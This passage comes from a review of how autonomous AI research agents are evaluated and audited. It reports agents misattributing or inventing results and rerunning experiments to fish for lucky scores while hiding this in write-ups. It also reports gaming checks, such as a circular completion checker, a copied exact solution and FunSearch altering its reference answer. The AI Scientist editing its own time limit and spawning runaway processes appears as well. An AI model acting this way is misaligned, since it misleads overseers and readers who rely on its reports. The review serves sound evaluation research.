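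*Apodex Discovery* (2026) argues for checking both an agent's answer and its reasoning. Outcomes show whether the agent succeeded but little about what went wrong, and in biology or chemistry they may take a long time to obtain in a laboratory. The paper proposes that one checker compare the answer with a hidden solution while another reads only the agent's trace. The second checker is not told whether the answer was right, which should keep it from judging the reasoning sound just because the answer was correct.

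Reading a trace still means relying on what the agent wrote. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test that avoids this, in which researchers change the evidence and check whether the agent's answer changes with it. If the agent gives the same answer after researchers reverse the data, it did not get that answer from the data, however good its written reasoning looks. In tests on biological data, agents responded more to reversed evidence when researchers hid the gene names, which suggests that the models' prior knowledge of those genes had overridden the data.

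An agent that sticks to its answer may be reasoning well. If a gene's well-established effect appears reversed in one dataset, a labelling error is a plausible explanation, and a human biologist would suspect one too. A good agent would still report the conflict between the data and the earlier findings. Hiding the gene names removes this justification, because the agent then has no earlier findings to weigh against the data.

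## Benchmarks of open-ended research and audits of the papers produced

In a simulated world, researchers can compare the law an agent proposes with the true one. An open research question has no known answer, so a benchmark has to grade the work in other ways. It can start with an integrity check, which compares the agent's paper with its code, logs and data to see whether the agent did what the paper describes. It can then apply a rubric, a list of conditions a good answer has to meet, written by an expert in the field. Human experts can do the grading, but they take a long time to check one paper against all its files, so large benchmarks rely on an LLM judge.

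### The integrity check in Into the Unknown

The benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is based on follow-ups that ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed to 15 of their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Each scientist also said what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed task descriptions and rubrics from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts.

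An agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a task description that lists every condition in the rubrics. It has no time limit and must submit a paper, the code and the execution logs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, grades each submission four times on integrity, completeness and scientific success. A submission meets a condition if it does so in at least three of the four gradings, and it passes a stage only if it meets every condition.

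Nine models attempted all 15 problems. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity check, one was complete, and none met all of the scientist's conditions for success.

| Model | Submissions passing the integrity check (of 15) | Submissions meeting at least 90% of integrity conditions | Average share of integrity conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
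| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Each of six other models | 0 | 0 | 54.4% to 66.5% |

The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the differences between models. The judge applied about 18 integrity conditions per submission. If a model met each condition independently with a probability of 98%, it would pass about 70% of the time. At 90% it would pass 15% of the time, and at 65% almost never. A paper can therefore fail the check even if most of it is accurate. On average, submissions met about 72% of their integrity conditions.

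The 114 failures are still serious. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Hard-coded results, where a program prints a fixed number as if it had computed it, appeared in only two submissions.

Lee and colleagues graded paperwork separately, under completeness, so missing paperwork does not explain the failures at the scientific stage. Twelve submissions met at least 90% of the success conditions, but 83 missed the scientific targets and 120 departed from the required method or protocol.

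Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the traces to find out why agents stopped short. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted weak checks of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

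Submissions from longer runs scored worse on integrity because the weaker models ran longer. The median run was 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Among submissions from the same model, running time made no clear difference.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such failures are fabrication, as people often describe them, by reanalysing all 540 gradings from the benchmark. The judge most often failed submissions because the paper did not match the work the agent had done. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions with different random seeds when the agent had run nine.

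Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 were traceable and 53 were unsupported: 47 matched a value that belonged to something else, and 6 had no source in the files. The sample contained too many easily traced numbers. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed, meaning that the agent did compute the number, but for another experiment, metric or run. Their figures imply that between a quarter and a third of all reported results in these papers were unsupported.

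One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method. In quantum computing, fidelity measures how closely one quantum state matches another, and 1 is a perfect match. The agent's files contain this number, but it comes from a run of the unconstrained baseline, an existing method used for comparison. Searching the files for the number would therefore not reveal the error. A reader would conclude that the new method is almost perfect, although the files show this only for the baseline, and a discovery system that built its next study on the paper would start from the same mistake.

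Other papers presented a standard deviation as an average error, or the result from one random seed as the average over three. One reported that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

This last case raises a problem with the 81%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong numbers, made by adding 7 to the last decimal place of reported ones, and 88% of these matched some entry in the files. An invented number would therefore often match something by chance, and an annotator could classify it as coming from the wrong source. The kind of entry a number matches is better evidence than the match itself. A match with the same measure from the baseline run is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced only a few numbers to unrelated lines such as timings.

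The distinction between misattribution and fabrication matters mainly because misattribution is easier to prevent. Software can insert each result into the paper directly from the file that records it. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) built part of this safeguard into SAGE, an agent system described in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*. SAGE checks the numbers in tables against a register of measured values and blanks out any it cannot verify. It does not check the text, so a paper can still describe a dataset or statistical test that the code never used.

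Misattribution is not necessarily innocent either. If the wrong numbers favored the agent's own method more often than chance would predict, careless record-keeping would be a poor explanation. The 81% also covers only numbers, not the 68 papers that claimed work the agent had not finished. There was also some cheating. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that the judge almost never flagged leaked test data, but Lee and colleagues counted 23 submissions that used held-out data during development.

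### Tracing a number to its source

Because a plain search accepts most misattributed numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks what each number refers to. It uses no language model and works in five steps:

1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column header and caption.
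2. It lists every number in the agent's result files, along with the labels that go with it. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in those does not show that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds the entries that equal the reported number after rounding.
4. It scores how well the words around the number match the labels of each entry, and keeps the best score.
5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.8749, these include 0.8747 and 0.8751.

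The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. The score is

shared words / (√(all different words) × √(words around the number)).

If 10 words surround a number and an entry's labels contain 6 words, 4 of which are also among the 10, there are 12 different words in total. The score is then 4 / (√12 × √10) ≈ 0.37.

One paper reported that the half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program certified this number because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than any decoy. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the program did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11. The human annotators reached the same verdict on both numbers.

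Of the 211 results people had labelled, the program certified 85, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. The threshold was fixed before anyone labelled a number, so the labels could not have influenced it. The tradeoff is that the program certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper.

The program did not certify the other 126 labelled results, but 80 of them were also traceable, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong for most of them. The program can miss a traceable number when a sentence reports several results, because the words about the other results lower its score. In a large grid of similar results, the decoys may match as well as the real number. Sometimes an irrelevant log line shares more words with the sentence than the correct entry does.

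A number with no source in the files may still be legitimate, because the agent may have computed it without saving it or quoted it from earlier literature. Certification establishes only that the record supports the number, and the experiment behind it can still be badly designed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task, along with the three best matches for each number. The model recognised 95% of the traceable results, compared with the program's 49%, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. The two methods agreed in accepting 52 of the labelled numbers not used for tuning, and 51 of these acceptances were right. A sensible procedure is therefore to let the program certify what it can, use the model to sort the rest, and have people check the doubtful cases.

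### Failures at every stage of a project

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom than *Into the Unknown*, where the agents knew which direction to take. Its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, consists of 100 tasks based on published papers in seven fields. The agent learns what scientists knew before the paper and what puzzle remained, but not the paper's method or conclusion. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a numerical target. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, producing 800 traces that averaged 92 steps.

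Experts first read complete traces, including the code and data, and wrote down whatever had gone wrong. They sorted these observations into 45 failure patterns and refined the definitions over five rounds of labelling. An LLM judge that could open files and run code then looked for the patterns in all 800 traces. It made 12,712 attributions, or about 16 per trace. These five patterns were among the most common:

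| Failure pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a critical flaw in its work but reports the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| The paper overstates the result and conceals negative findings | 78.1% |
| The conclusion does not follow from the method | 77.5% |
| The code does something other than what the paper describes | 72.1% |
| The agent validates its result in a circular way or by a shortcut | 69.0% |

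In a project on forecasting the energy load of heating and cooling systems, for example, an agent found that its baseline was broken. Changing one line would have fixed it, but the agent left it broken and opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that baseline.

Tasks with a numerical target allowed a different kind of failure. In one of them, an agent had to learn from data how to solve a set of equations. The task's instructions included the exact solution to one equation, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data. Its error was almost zero, so a score based on accuracy alone would have been high.

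Ordinary engineering problems such as crashes made up only 7.9% of the attributions. The frequency of invented results varied widely between models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 traces for Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 for Qwen 3.7 Max. The common patterns in the table varied much less. Better models may therefore invent fewer results without becoming much better at matching their conclusions to their evidence.

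Fei and colleagues trace most of the failures to one missing ability: checking one's own work and changing course when it does not hold up. They attribute the problem to the models rather than the scaffolds because the same patterns appeared in all eight model-scaffold combinations. But their design cannot separate the effects of the two, because six of the eight models ran in the same scaffold, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one. They did not test whether a different scaffold would help, but they suggest a plausible change. If an agent writes that its own result is uninterpretable, the scaffold could reject the paper until the agent changes either the result or the claim.

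The percentages also depend on the judge. On 50 traces labelled by experts, 85% of the judge's attributions matched the experts', and it found 81% of the failures they had found. A simpler judge, which read only the transcript in a single call, found 64%. As in the audits by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, access to the files made many failures visible. However, the experts had used the same 50 traces to refine the failure patterns, so the judge might do worse on new traces.

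### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether agents can make a discovery comparable to a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval, and an article of the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises it. The agents had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a 2026 paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen that paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) and no internet access.

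By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong baseline. But it slowed down training, and with equal training time it achieved only 15% of SDPO's improvement. The method seems to be copied from earlier techniques. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the research look better than it was. When the agents failed to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score. Earlier experiments had provoked this kind of post-hoc selection under controlled conditions, but here nothing had been planted to encourage it. The traces show that both agents knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's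 did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without saying that the methods had little effect or that similar ones already existed.

The program for tracing numbers could not catch this and might well certify the result, because the best of several lucky runs did come from the run that the paper names. To find the problem, a reader needs a provenance record that includes the unsuccessful runs and the reason for each repeat.

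InnovationEval so far compares agents with a single human invention. The results are weak evidence of how the agents would do on another invention, especially where experiments are cheaper or existing methods are weaker.

### Grading by scientists

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses "shadow evaluations", in which an agent receives the central question of a good but unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade what it produces. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot have read the answer. The paper's authors are probably the best judges of an answer because they know the difficulties from working on the question themselves. Kirgis and colleagues prefer this method to sending AI-generated papers to blind peer review, which is overstretched and inconsistent.

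The evaluation used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. The agents handled the engineering well but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. But these rejections do not depend on an LLM judge or on a rule that a paper must meet every condition.

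In an earlier audit, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports written by their system, Kosmos, which alternates between analysing a dataset and searching the literature before it writes a report. The scientists judged 79% of the statements accurate. The share was 86% for statements based on data analysis, 82% for those based on the literature, and 58% for those that combined or interpreted findings. The last group contained only 19 statements, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Still, the order is what one would expect from AutoResearchEval, where conclusions failed far more often than the software did.

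The 79% rate applies to individual statements, so it isn't directly comparable to the 21 passes out of 135. If each statement has an independent 79% chance of being accurate, a report with 20 statements has only about a 1% chance of being accurate throughout. Such a report can still provide a few promising leads, but anyone who wants to cite it has to check each statement first.

### How reliable the LLM judges are

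To compare their judge with human experts, Lee and colleagues had each original paper's author read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups and answer questions about them. They split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the judge agreed with each one that the rubric covered. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. Averaged over papers, it agreed with 80% of the major weaknesses that the experts would raise as reviewers and 69% of their criticisms of scientific quality and impact.

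The last figure reflects a difference that is hard to put in a rubric. In one case, the judge gave a paper full credit for comparing its method with several earlier ones. The expert saw the same comparisons but objected that they did not explain why the new method took the form it did.

The perfect agreement on the first question is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison starts from the experts' criticisms. It can reveal faults that the judge misses, but not faults that the judge reports where an expert would find none. A judge that failed every paper on every condition would also have agreed with all 41. The questions also concerned the papers' scientific merits, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the integrity check works, since that check depends on the logs and code.

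Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the integrity check by having a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubrics. It passed 12 of them, whereas the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. The two judges disagreed on eight submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

The second judge passed 5 of the 6 sampled submissions that had originally passed and 7 of the 24 that had failed. If those rates held for all 135 submissions, about 50 would pass, compared with the original 21. Simply doubling the 21 would be wrong because the sample deliberately included many submissions that had passed. The pass rate clearly depends on the judge, though the estimate of 50 is very rough because the sample is so small.

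The judges also agreed only modestly on individual conditions. They gave the same verdict on 81% of the integrity conditions, but they would have agreed on about 70% by chance because both marked most conditions as met. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two human annotators who traced numbers reached a kappa of 0.89, though on a narrower task.

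Each judge was fairly consistent with itself. GPT-6 Astra's four gradings led to different integrity verdicts for only 11 of the 135 submissions. Repeating a grading with the same judge therefore reveals little about whether it is right. Human experts have not settled the conditions on which the two judges disagreed, so the stricter judge may be too strict or the other too lenient.

GPT-6 Astra also graded its own submissions and ranked them first, which looks like a conflict of interest. But the second judge, made by Anthropic, also found the fewest faults in submissions from OpenAI's models, so favouritism cannot easily explain the ranking. Compared with the first judge, the second was most lenient towards Anthropic's models, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

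A judge may also look at too little of a paper. GPT-6 Astra checked each submission against only two or three conditions about where its numbers came from. It rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol on integrity, but the tracing program certified 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers and 63% of Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its main results correctly and the others less carefully, but they have not labelled enough of its numbers to be sure.

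### Missing comparisons and short shelf lives

None of these benchmarks had human scientists attempt the same tasks under the same rules. Many human papers would presumably also fail a rule that every condition must hold. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a program that recomputed about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of them. The scores therefore measure how far agents are from a stated standard rather than from ordinary scientific practice.

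The tasks also leave out much of what makes autonomous discovery risky. Both large benchmarks exclude research that needs a physical laboratory, so they do not cover errors caused by mislabelled samples or faulty instruments. Agents receive questions that scientists already consider worth asking, whereas a system that picks its own questions may test many implausible ones and produce more false positives. No later project builds on an agent's paper, so the benchmarks do not measure how far a wrong result spreads or whether a later experiment would correct it.

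Scores go out of date within months. *Into the Unknown* (Lee et al., October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of its 15 submissions, its successor Opus 5.5 on 4, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and GPT-6 Astra on 11. By November, newer models were available. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested two of them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although the two newest led its general index of AI capabilities. The October pass rates therefore do not describe the newer models, and a higher general score does not guarantee dependable work.

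Benchmark questions can also become less useful over time because models may train on them or their answers. AutoResearchEval uses published papers, so a model may have learned the withheld conclusion during training. Into the Unknown reduces this risk by using unpublished research directions, but it lost some of that protection when Lee and colleagues released the submissions. They hope developers will use the benchmark to train better agents, but an agent trained on its rubrics might learn to satisfy their conditions without becoming more careful about anything they leave out.

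InnovationEval started to become outdated before Epoch AI published it, because newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up. The test could no longer measure invention in such a model, but it still measured execution. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 matched the original result, and Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and it did not match the result either.

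## Failures reported by people who built or reran whole systems

People who build or rerun a discovery system find failures that benchmarks miss because nobody defined them in advance. The fullest record of such failures is for The AI Scientist, which automates machine-learning research.

### The AI Scientist and its time limit

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the system with academic partners, presents its first release as proof that the whole process of machine-learning research could be automated. In that version, a user supplied a template, a working program that trained a small model. The system proposed variations on it, searched a literature database to check that they were new, and edited the code with a coding assistant. It then ran up to five experiments per idea, each limited to two hours, and wrote a paper.

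*The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced the system of the same name, reports that when some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote an experiment script that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in. In a third run, it saved a copy of the model at every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

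The developers retold these events in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. It shows code changes from the system, including one that raises the time limit from two hours to four. The developers found such edits easy to spot and fix, but expect a more capable system to be harder to oversee.

The edits are weak evidence of intent to escape control, since programmers also raise a time limit when a job runs out of time. But they do show that a limit is unreliable if the system can edit it. The two accounts disagree about the protection in place. In the anecdote collection, the developers describe a "controlled sandbox", an isolated environment for running code, but the 2024 paper reports "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommends strict isolation, restricted internet access and a cap on storage. The ability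 to edit code was also useful. When one template failed to create an output folder, every run that produced a paper had found and fixed the error.

Dharna and colleagues also include a case from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and an automatic evaluator scores them. FunSearch found the reference answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. This is more damaging than extending a time limit, which uses more computing time, because it makes the score meaningless.

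### An independent rerun

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the 2024 system on their own task, which was to reduce the energy used by programs that predict how people will rate films. Baumgart, then a third-year computer science student, wrote a template for one such program. The system, running on GPT-4o, added ten ideas to two that the researchers had supplied. It labelled all 12 as new, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training models on small groups of examples.

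Five of the 12 experiments (42%) failed because the system could not fix errors in its code. With so few experiments, the underlying rate of such failures could plausibly be from about a fifth to two thirds.

Even experiments that ran could give wrong results. One idea supplied to the system concerned cross-validation, which measures a model's accuracy by splitting the data into parts and testing on each part after training on the others. Beel and Baumgart had published on a variant called e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by adjusting the number of parts. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five parts, but its code used two every time. The system also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. Its results made the variant look better than the standard method, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the variant can, by design, only save energy.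 The resulting paper cited none of the existing work on e-fold cross-validation, although the database contained it under that name.

The seven experiments that ran produced seven papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, but did not discuss the accompanying rise in memory use. Each paper took about $6 in model fees and three and a half hours of human work.

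The system's built-in reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. Because it rejected almost everything, its verdicts are little evidence that it could recognise bad papers.

### The workshop paper

In 2025 the developers submitted three papers written by a newer version of the system, The AI Scientist v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. This version, which Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested for planted flaws, needs no template because it writes its own starting code and explores many variants in a branching search. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

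*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the outcome of three workshop submissions. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The developers had decided beforehand to withdraw all three whatever the verdict, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring one.

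This shows that a paper whose text no person has edited can satisfy workshop reviewers. It is much weaker evidence of what the system usually produces, because the developers picked the most promising output at every stage. For the successful paper, they chose one of 25 ideas, one of eight attempts at the experiment and one of 24 write-ups. They also checked that the code implemented the idea correctly, which it did not in the e-fold experiment. Lu and colleagues correctly point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same paper along with many others, at greater total cost, but a user would still have to find the good one.

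The workshop's bar was also fairly low, since it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each have an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one will be accepted about 97% of the time. The developers' own reviewers concluded that one of their three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

Acceptance also does not establish that a result is correct. The successful paper reported that a method had not worked, which suited a workshop on negative results. But a bug in the code can also make a good method fail, and someone reading only the paper could hardly tell whether the method or the code was at fault.

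The *Nature* paper lists the system's common failures: underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, a lack of methodological rigour, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. The supplementary material adds that the system sometimes described a negative result as an improvement or invented details such as the hardware used. In some experiments, the language model being trained had access to text it was supposed to predict, which inflated its scores. The developers advise readers to treat the generated papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their content at face value.

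They expect newer models to remove many of these problems, and found that an updated version of the built-in reviewer gave papers higher scores when the system ran on more recent models. With GPT-4o, the reviewer had wrongly rejected 88% of accepted conference papers, much as Beel and colleagues found. With o4-mini, a later OpenAI model, it wrongly rejected only 17% of them, but accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected in 2025. It did as well as human reviewers (66%) on a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of error. Still, because it accepted about half of the rejected papers, its higher scores are weak evidence that the research has become sound.

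### The Jr. AI Scientist

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system with a narrower task and recorded what went wrong. The system imitates a student who has just joined a laboratory. It receives one published paper and its code, identifies a limitation, and tries to improve the method. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes the programs.

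DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer, gave papers from Miyai and colleagues' system an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. The researchers also checked the papers for invented content and submitted them to a conference for AI-written research. These checks revealed enough problems that they warned against putting such systems to use right away.

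One risk they report is review-score hacking, in which a paper's score rises without any improvement in the research. They also had difficulty getting the system to cite other work properly and interpret its results correctly, and they found its fabricated descriptions hard to detect. People therefore still had to read the papers closely, even when an AI reviewer gave them high scores. These readers had an advantage that most lack, because two of the three starting papers were Miyai's own.

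The system's design also risks the statistical error of stopping when the result looks good. In its second stage, it keeps modifying the new method until the result beats the original, for up to 50 rounds. If all 50 versions were exactly as good as the original, and every score, including the original's, contained the same amount of independent random noise, the chance that at least one version scored higher would be 50/51, or 98%.

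Miyai and colleagues restricted the coding agent to reading and writing files in its working folder, and separate software ran the programs. This restriction alone would not have prevented the runaway processes of 2024, because the command that caused them was in the experiment script.

### One idea from proposal to failure

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how far language models could get with simple tools and little scaffolding. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revision and the paper's outline, while Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three of the four ideas that reached the experimental stage failed. One of the three, labelled WM-1, concerned planning in an uncertain world.

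Some AI systems plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. A planner uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. The agents proposed combining two published methods. One trains the planner and the world model together but assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, while the other allows for chance but trains the world model separately. The combined system would train a world model that allows for chance together with its planner, so that the model becomes most accurate in the predictions that matter most for planning. On slippery ice near a pit, for example, such a system should learn to take a longer but safer path.

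A researcher who worked on one of the source papers confirmed that the gap was real but warned that the work would be difficult and require a lot of computation. Another specialist noticed that the proposal left out a necessary network. The agents nevertheless planned to finish within six hours on one GPU.

Claude Code first made mathematical errors in updating the model's internal state. The planner was designed to handle one situation at a time, but the training program gave it many at once. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps, and the job hit the cloud service's time limit. Claude Code then replaced the tree search, the core of the proposal, with actor-critic, a simpler standard method. It said the change preserved the project's main idea.

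The evaluation agent caught the substitution and called the method's name a misnomer. It also found that the experiment could not have tested the hypothesis. The agents ran it on FrozenLake, a small game in which a player must cross ice without falling into holes. Both the new method and the baseline had a catastrophe rate of zero, so even a faithful implementation could not have done better than the baseline. The agents also used only one random seed, which cannot show how much the result varies by chance.

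### Six failure modes and four principles

Trehan and Chopra group the failures they observed into six modes, two of which occurred in WM-1. They call falling back on a simpler method *implementation drift*, and they count the single seed and the overly easy game as *a lack of scientific taste*.

Another failure is *bias towards training data*. In an attempt based on the card game Hanabi, the coding model kept installing an outdated library, even after repeated failures and instructions to use another. When an unrelated error occurred, it attributed the error to the new library and went back to the old one.

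Agents had memory problems on long projects. They lost track of earlier settings, called their own functions incorrectly, and outlined a paper from the latest results without rereading the original idea.

*Insufficient domain knowledge* was clearest in the WM-2 attempt, where the agents had to rebuild an existing method as a baseline. They gave it rewards of zero instead of the real ones, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below its established level, but the agents still compared the new method with it.

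The sixth failure mode is *overexcitement*. Agents declared success after obvious failures, and drafts described ordinary work as the first in its field. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to please people causes this, but did not test that explanation.

The fourth attempt succeeded, partly because of how people chose and handled it. Trehan and Chopra picked the idea because it looked easy to carry out. The plan was to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by asking the model the same thing several times and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The method missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks, and an agent changed the project into a study of why it failed. The change was sensible, but the first new hypothesis predicted that the method would do poorly on a benchmark where it already had. The second was a better test because it used a different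 benchmark.

Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper. According to the submission form, AI did at least 95% of the experiments, analysis and writing. The human contribution mattered more than that figure suggests, because people noticed meaningless output that the agents had missed and edited the draft to tone down its claims.

Trehan and Chopra draw four design principles from the attempts:

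- Keep early plans general and add technical details later, because details such as library names lead models back to outdated habits.
- Verify every stage, and judge results from raw data and logs instead of the agent's own summary.
- Plan for failure by preparing several hypotheses and by checking code before running it.
- Log everything, including decisions and the reasons for them.

The second principle has the most support from other work, since audits with access to logs and code found far more flaws than audits of papers alone. The others are reasonable but untested. Trehan and Chopra changed several parts of their system without measuring the effect of each change, so they cannot say which ones helped. Some remedies also caused new problems. For example, the session logs they added to help with memory grew long, and the agents then had too many files to manage.

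### Failures that recur

Several problems appear in more than one report.

| Failure | Lu and colleagues | Beel and colleagues | Trehan and Chopra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code does not carry out the idea | Incorrect implementations | Number of parts stuck at two | Tree search abandoned |
| Results misread or oversold | Negative result called an improvement | One-second gain presented as a success | Success declared after failure |
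| Weak experimental design | Lack of rigour | Standard method not rerun | One seed, test too easy |
| Invented or wrong details | Hardware invented | Wrong numbers in four of seven papers | Not reported |
| Poor citations | Inaccurate references | Existing work on the same method missed | Not reported |

Miyai and colleagues also report problems with citations, fabricated descriptions and the interpretation of results. Problems with interpreting results thus appear in all four accounts. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent observations would be, because the Jr. AI Scientist was built on The AI Scientist v2 and all the systems used similar language models. AutoResearchEval's large catalogue of failures provides better support, where overstated papers and mismatches between code and paper were also among the most common failures.

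When faced with a time limit, The AI Scientist tried to change the limit, while Claude Code in WM-1 changed the research. An edit to the time limit is visible in the code, and better isolation can prevent it. Isolation can't prevent a change to the research, because that breaks no rule of the computing environment. Someone has to compare the finished program with the original proposal to notice such a change.

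### Evidence from a few cases

This kind of detail is the main strength of case reports. A failure rate would not have shown that WM-1 went wrong at three separate points, or that fixing the code would still have left a useless test. Case reports also draw on knowledge that a general grader may lack. Beel and Baumgart could recognise an impossible result because they had worked on the method.

The same reports are a poor guide to how often these systems fail. Three failures in four attempts are compatible with a true failure rate from about 30% to 95%, and the rate depends heavily on which ideas the researchers choose. The AI Scientist wrote hundreds of papers, but its developers say only that it "occasionally" tried to get around its limits. Dharna and colleagues collected anecdotes because they were surprising, so their collection leaves out ordinary runs. Developers also decide which of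 their own failures to publish, and may not recognise some of them.

Newer models have since replaced those behind all these cases, and some of the failures have probably become rarer. In the test by Beel and colleagues, which used a model from 2024, 42% of the experiments failed because the code would not run. In AutoResearchEval, which tested models from 2026, crashes and similar problems were only a small share of the recorded failures. The two results measure different things, but they suggest that newer systems more often produce a finished paper, where mistakes are harder to notice than a crash.

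## Discovery claims checked by laboratory experiment

An audit of code and logs can show that an agent misreported its work in a paper, but a claim can be false even when the work is reported accurately. A laboratory experiment can expose such false claims because it provides evidence from outside the system. These experiments are slow and expensive, so few claims by discovery systems have been tested this way, and scientists still dispute some of the outcomes.

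### Why prospective tests are stronger

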